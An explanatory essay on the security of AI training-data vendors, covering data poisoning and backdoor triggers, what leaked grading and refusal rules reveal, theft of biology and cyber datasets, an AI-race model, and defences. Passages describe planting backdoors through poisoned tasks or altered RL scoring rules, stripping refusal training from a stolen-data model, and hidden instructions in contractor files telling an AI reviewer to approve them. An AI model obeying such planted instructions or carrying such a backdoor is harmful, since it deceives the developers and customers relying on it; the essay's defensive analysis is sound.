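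### Tampering with the data

*Poisoning* means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. The aim is often a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase (the *trigger*) appears in a request. Suppose an intruder changed the answers and grading rules in a vendor's accounting tasks so that a model got full marks for approving any invoice with a certain code. The trained model would seem careful in ordinary tests. Unlike copying, which leaves the developer's data intact, poisoning may lead a developer to train on bad data and sell the resulting model without knowing.

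Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data an attack needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set, and that 100 documents generally weren't enough.

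If 250 documents were also enough to poison a model trained on ten trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000004% of the total, and nobody would find them by reading samples. But the experiment only tested models much smaller than today's best, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish, which is far simpler than approving false invoices. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes both points and concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

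Expert data is harder to poison unnoticed because the sets are small. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model stays roughly constant as the training set grows. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, though the number needed there may differ from the 250 that were enough in pretraining. In a set the size of the one Mercor used to train Qwen, 250 altered tasks would make up 13% of it, and the experts who check each other's work would probably notice them, unless the data was altered after they checked it.

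Some training methods also give attackers less to corrupt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines a form of reinforcement learning (RL) in which a fixed rule, rather than a person or a second model, scores the model's attempts. This method uses no outside ratings of which answer people prefer, so an attacker can't poison them. However, a developer that buys an RL environment from a vendor also buys its scoring rule, and if an intruder has altered that rule, the training will reward the wrong behaviour.

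The main official guidance on these risks is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and their counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. According to the guidance, poisoning some large public datasets would cost about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Private data is safer from poisoning because outsiders would have to break in or get hired to edit it.

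The NSA recommends computing a *cryptographic hash* of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Whoever revises the data should sign the new version, and people should be able to add to the log of changes but not rewrite it. These measures reveal tampering after the data is signed, but they don't help if a contractor wrote a poisoned task and then signed it.

The guidance also suggests adding more clean data, so that good examples outnumber the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, cast doubt on this, since a great deal of extra clean text didn't protect their larger models.

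A developer that trains on stolen files is more exposed to poisoning than other developers, because it can't ask the owner for the original hashes and has to trust a criminal who may have changed the files.

### What grading rules give away

Suppose a leaked grading rule requires a model to get a manager's approval before it sends a payment of more than $10,000. A rival would learn that the developer plans to let its model make payments, and how large a payment the model will be able to send without approval. Other parts of an order for training data are just as informative.

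| Part of the order | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Subjects and number of tasks | Which jobs the developer hopes to automate next |
| Grading rules | What it counts as good work, and which mistakes worry it |
| Required difficulty | How well its current model does, since vendors match tasks to the model |
| Simulated software | Which programs its agents will operate |
| Delivery dates | Roughly when it will train the next model |

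Fenkell warns that training data reveals laboratories' priorities. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the developers act as if he is right. Kannegieter notes that Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor because it feared that secrets about its product development had leaked.

Most of this information goes out of date when the developer releases its model, because anyone can then see what the model does. A leak therefore helps a commercial rival for perhaps a few months. It might help a foreign military for longer if the orders concerned defence work, which customers never see.

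Rules about what a model should refuse are also sensitive because they could help an attacker get around the refusals. To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, someone has to write down which ones are too dangerous to answer, with examples of what to refuse and what to allow, and an attacker could study those examples. The developer could change the rules after a leak, but it would have to retrain the model.

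### Biology and cyber operations

Developers also need expert data on dangerous subjects. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they need difficult questions with correct answers, which only specialists can write. To test whether it can break into computers, they need realistic networks for it to attack.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from about 2025, describes one such test. A model took more than 246 actions to infiltrate a simulated copy of the Equifax network that hackers breached in 2017. Such a simulation works much like an RL environment. If it scores each attempt automatically, whoever holds it can use it to train a model as well as test one.

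A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and close the accounts of customers who keep making them, but neither safeguard applies to a stolen copy of its dataset. A thief with enough computing power and skill could train an open model on the stolen data and leave out the training to refuse.

How much this would add to the danger depends on the field. Hackers can already get capable models cheaply, so a stolen set of cyber exercises might improve their tools only a little. Biology could be worse because less of the practical knowledge is public, though a person would still need materials and laboratory skill to use a model's instructions. These judgments are based on how training works, not on any known incident. A leak in either field would be permanent. Such datasets are usually a small part of a vendor's business, so restricting access to them is a small burden compared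 with the harm they could do.

### Theft and the AI race

A theft could also change how carefully the leading developer behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety effort s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

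The teams also differ in what they want. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the version where every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the leader's margin in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected value from winning is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. It has no reason to compete as long as

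s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore make a safety effort of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and the second team 0.3. If the second team steals enough data to reach 0.7, the leader's margin shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's margin | Leader's safety effort | Risk of disaster |
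|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, before the theft | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.2, after the theft | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.6, before the theft | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2, after the theft | 0.4 | 60% |

The thief still loses the race in both cases. The danger grows because the leader drops precautions to stay in front.

However, a margin of 0.4 is a lot to lose to one theft. In this model, a capability of 1 equals what a team would gain by abandoning safety altogether, and nobody knows how many months of progress that represents. If a stolen dataset cut the margin by only 0.02, the risk would rise by 2 percentage points at an enmity of 1, or by 4 points at an enmity of 0.5 if the margin was already below 0.5.

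Thieves who sell a dataset to several buyers could also make more teams competitive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five if capabilities are random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is known.

Leaked plans have a less obvious effect, because teams learn about each other from them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average risk is 67% whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. At an enmity of 0.5, it falls from 56% to 42% when both capabilities become known, so a leak could make a mild rivalry slightly safer. The risk is lowest when no team knows even its own capability, but theft can't bring that about.

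Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of their model's simplifications. Real teams know each other's abilities only roughly, may dislike some rivals more than others, and would cut their precautions gradually. The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas today's developers release new AI models every few months and can learn from each other's accidents. In the model, a leader with a comfortable margin spends it on safety, but a real company might use it to earn more money or get further ahead.

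A commenter in *ai arms race*, a collection of discussions on the LessWrong forum, objects that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. A bookkeeping agent that invents entries won't sell, so a team that neglects this kind of safety loses capability too. The objection is good where failures are frequent and customers see them, but weaker for a rare, catastrophic failure that no customer has seen yet.

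Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing technologies and discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity. In the example above, the smaller margin of 0.2 would leave the risk at its original 40% if enmity fell from 1 to a third. But theft is a poor substitute for sharing, because the victim didn't agree to it and gets nothing back. If the theft raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk afterwards would be 75% instead of 60%. The model gives us a good reason to think that theft makes a tense race more dangerous, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

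### More attacks since September

AI has made break-ins easier to attempt. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He said attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers run, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

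Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers combine automated tools, originally written to test defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, but they are noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and good basic practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

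American agencies describe the same trend. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on December 5, reports automated campaigns around the world since at least October. (The Trump administration has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that CISA has responded to "numerous" such attacks and that the FBI hasn't identified those responsible.

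These warnings cover organisations of every kind, but the FBI specifically mentions systems that partners and suppliers use. A data vendor supplies some of the world's most valuable companies, and thousands of its contractors log in from home. If an attempt costs almost nothing, it is also worth trying to steal datasets that would sell for only a few thousand dollars, which smaller vendors may have assumed nobody would bother to take.

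### Six defences

A vendor should start by listing its datasets and ranking them by how much harm a leak would do. The NSA recommends such a ranking so that an organisation can match its encryption and access rules to the sensitivity of the data. A vendor would probably rank biology tasks, cyber tasks and customers' plans highest, and old off-the-shelf tasks lowest. Staff have to spend time on the ranking and repeat it as tasks go out of date. It also misses copies that nobody recorded, such as a grading rule that an employee pasted into an office chat.

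The developer can give each supplier only the information it needs. A vendor that writes tasks about unpaid bills needs examples of the current model's mistakes, but it doesn't need the next model's release date or the rest of the training plan. However, experts who don't know the purpose of a task may write a worse one, and even with these limits, the tasks themselves reveal a good deal. The FBI similarly recommends giving programs access that expires quickly and covers a single job, instead of permanent keys. Engineers then have more access to manage, and a thief can still use a stolen key until it expires.

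Vendors should also keep customers' projects apart, with separate storage, logins and encryption keys. Suppose a vendor has eight customers, and any system it runs has a 3% chance of a break-in each year. If all eight share one system, there is a 3% chance that they all lose their data. If each has its own system, there is a 22% chance that at least one loses its data, assuming the break-ins are independent. The average number of customers affected is 0.24 a year either way. Separation therefore makes losses more frequent, but a thief gets much less data from each break-in. The vendor has to pay for duplicate systems and can't easily reuse work from one project in another. The Mercor breach began with a compromised program, and separation fails if every system runs the same one.

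A stricter measure is to keep the data in a controlled workspace. Experts work on a remote computer that doesn't let them download anything, and the developer trains its model where the data is stored, as Ukraine's partners do with its drone footage. The NSA also recommends *secure enclaves*, protected areas that isolate sensitive data while a computer processes it. These workspaces are expensive, and they irritate people who are used to their own software. They can't stop an expert from photographing the screen or remembering a good task, and administrators can usually still access the data.

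A thief who gets past these barriers still has to copy the files, so the vendor should log copying and raise an alarm when someone takes too much. It is better to count tasks than gigabytes, because interview videos are huge and written tasks are tiny, so a thief could take every task and stay under a limit designed for video. If an expert normally opens five tasks a day, an alarm at 50 would catch most bulk copying. A patient thief who took 20 a day would need more than three months to collect a set of about 2,000, and some of the tasks would be stale by then. The drawback is false alarms. If 10,000 people use the platform and one in a thousand sets off the alarm on an ordinary day, the vendor has ten innocent cases to check that day.

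Finally, the vendor should rehearse its response to an attack, though no response can bring back files that have already been stolen. Because automated attacks move fast, the FBI advises setting up systems to cut off stolen logins and isolate affected machines automatically, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. In a rehearsal, the vendor can check whether this works and whether staff know which customers to call. It can also see how much disruption a false alarm would cause. One that locked out all of the vendor's contractors could waste much of a day's work.

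Two further pieces of advice matter especially to data vendors. The FBI warns that outsiders can hide instructions in documents that an organisation's AI tools read, and it wants those tools to need a person's approval before they change records. A vendor that uses a model to review experts' work faces this risk, because a contractor's file could contain an instruction to approve it. The NSA recommends digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. That looks more urgent now than in 2025. Skinner mentions a recent warning from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, that advances in AI could threaten existing encryption standards.

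### Should governments protect data vendors?

Kannegieter wants the American government to help protect the vendors whose data matters most to the country. It could warn them about specific threats, test their defences, and help them respond to an attack. The NSA already offers security services to companies that work for the Pentagon, so a vendor with military contracts, such as Surge AI, may already qualify. The FBI also assesses businesses' vulnerability to spies through its Business Alliance Initiative.

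The government is already doing some of this for AI developers. In December 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the laboratories to counter these services (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The laboratories are also recruiting former intelligence staff, including people from the CIA, to strengthen their own defences (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A small vendor may hold some of the same secrets but can't compete for such staff.

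An article in The Cipher Brief offers a longer list of proposals for protecting developers' unreleased models. It recommends making AI and advanced computing an official critical-infrastructure sector, with one agency in charge of supporting it, and creating a centre where companies could share information about attacks. It also recommends that agencies publish voluntary security guidelines, like those that American laboratories follow for dangerous microbes. The article cites experts who think that no internet-connected system that relies on commercial security products can currently withstand an attack by a determined government.

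The best argument for government help is that vendors don't suffer all the harm a leak can cause. If stolen biology tasks made an attack easier, the victims would be people with no connection to the vendor, so even a sensible company would spend too little on protecting those tasks. Also, only a government can tell a vendor that a foreign spy agency has been discussing it.

But vendors can solve much of the problem without a spy agency. If basic practice stops nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen, vendors can buy most of the protection they need, and their customers are rich enough to insist on it in contracts. A vendor as large as Mercor hardly needs a subsidy. It would also be odd for taxpayers to pay to protect datasets that a vendor sells to Chinese developers anyway. The government could reasonably offer warnings and testing to vendors that hold dangerous or secret material, and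 make good basic security a condition of the help. A programme for the whole industry would be harder to justify.

Kannegieter also argues that if rivals can steal expert data and distil models, computing power becomes a more important advantage, and the export controls that protect it matter more too. This follows if data is as hard to guard as he fears. But keeping a lead would then depend more on controls that Chinese companies have already found ways around.

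### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Companies that accept the government's protection may also have to accept its supervision. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says some leading AI companies might not want the kind of governance that applies to traditional defence companies. For a data vendor, such governance could mean inspections and limits on whom it may hire or sell to.

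The public might also learn less. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published list of defences would help attackers. But a company that hides its datasets from thieves also hides them from authors looking for their own books, contractors who suspect their work has been misused, and researchers who want to know what a model learned.

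Secrecy can also leave government officials knowing less than thieves. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about unreleased American models than American security officials know. The same could happen with training data, since a thief might know what was in a dataset while the regulator had only a one-page summary of it.

Secure systems can make some kinds of scrutiny easier. An inspector could examine a dataset in the same controlled workspace that the experts use, without taking a copy. The change log that the NSA recommends for tracing poisoned tasks would also help an employer trace tasks that a contractor had copied from the employer's files. A vendor with something to hide might therefore prefer not to keep such a log, so a government that pays for protection should require one.

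A developer could also give a regulator the hashes of its training files without the files themselves. If someone later sued, the developer would have to produce files that matched the hashes, so it couldn't replace an embarrassing one. But the regulator couldn't tell from the hashes whether the list of hashes was complete. A developer that had trained on stolen tasks could leave them off, and the regulator would need an informant or access to the training computers to find out.
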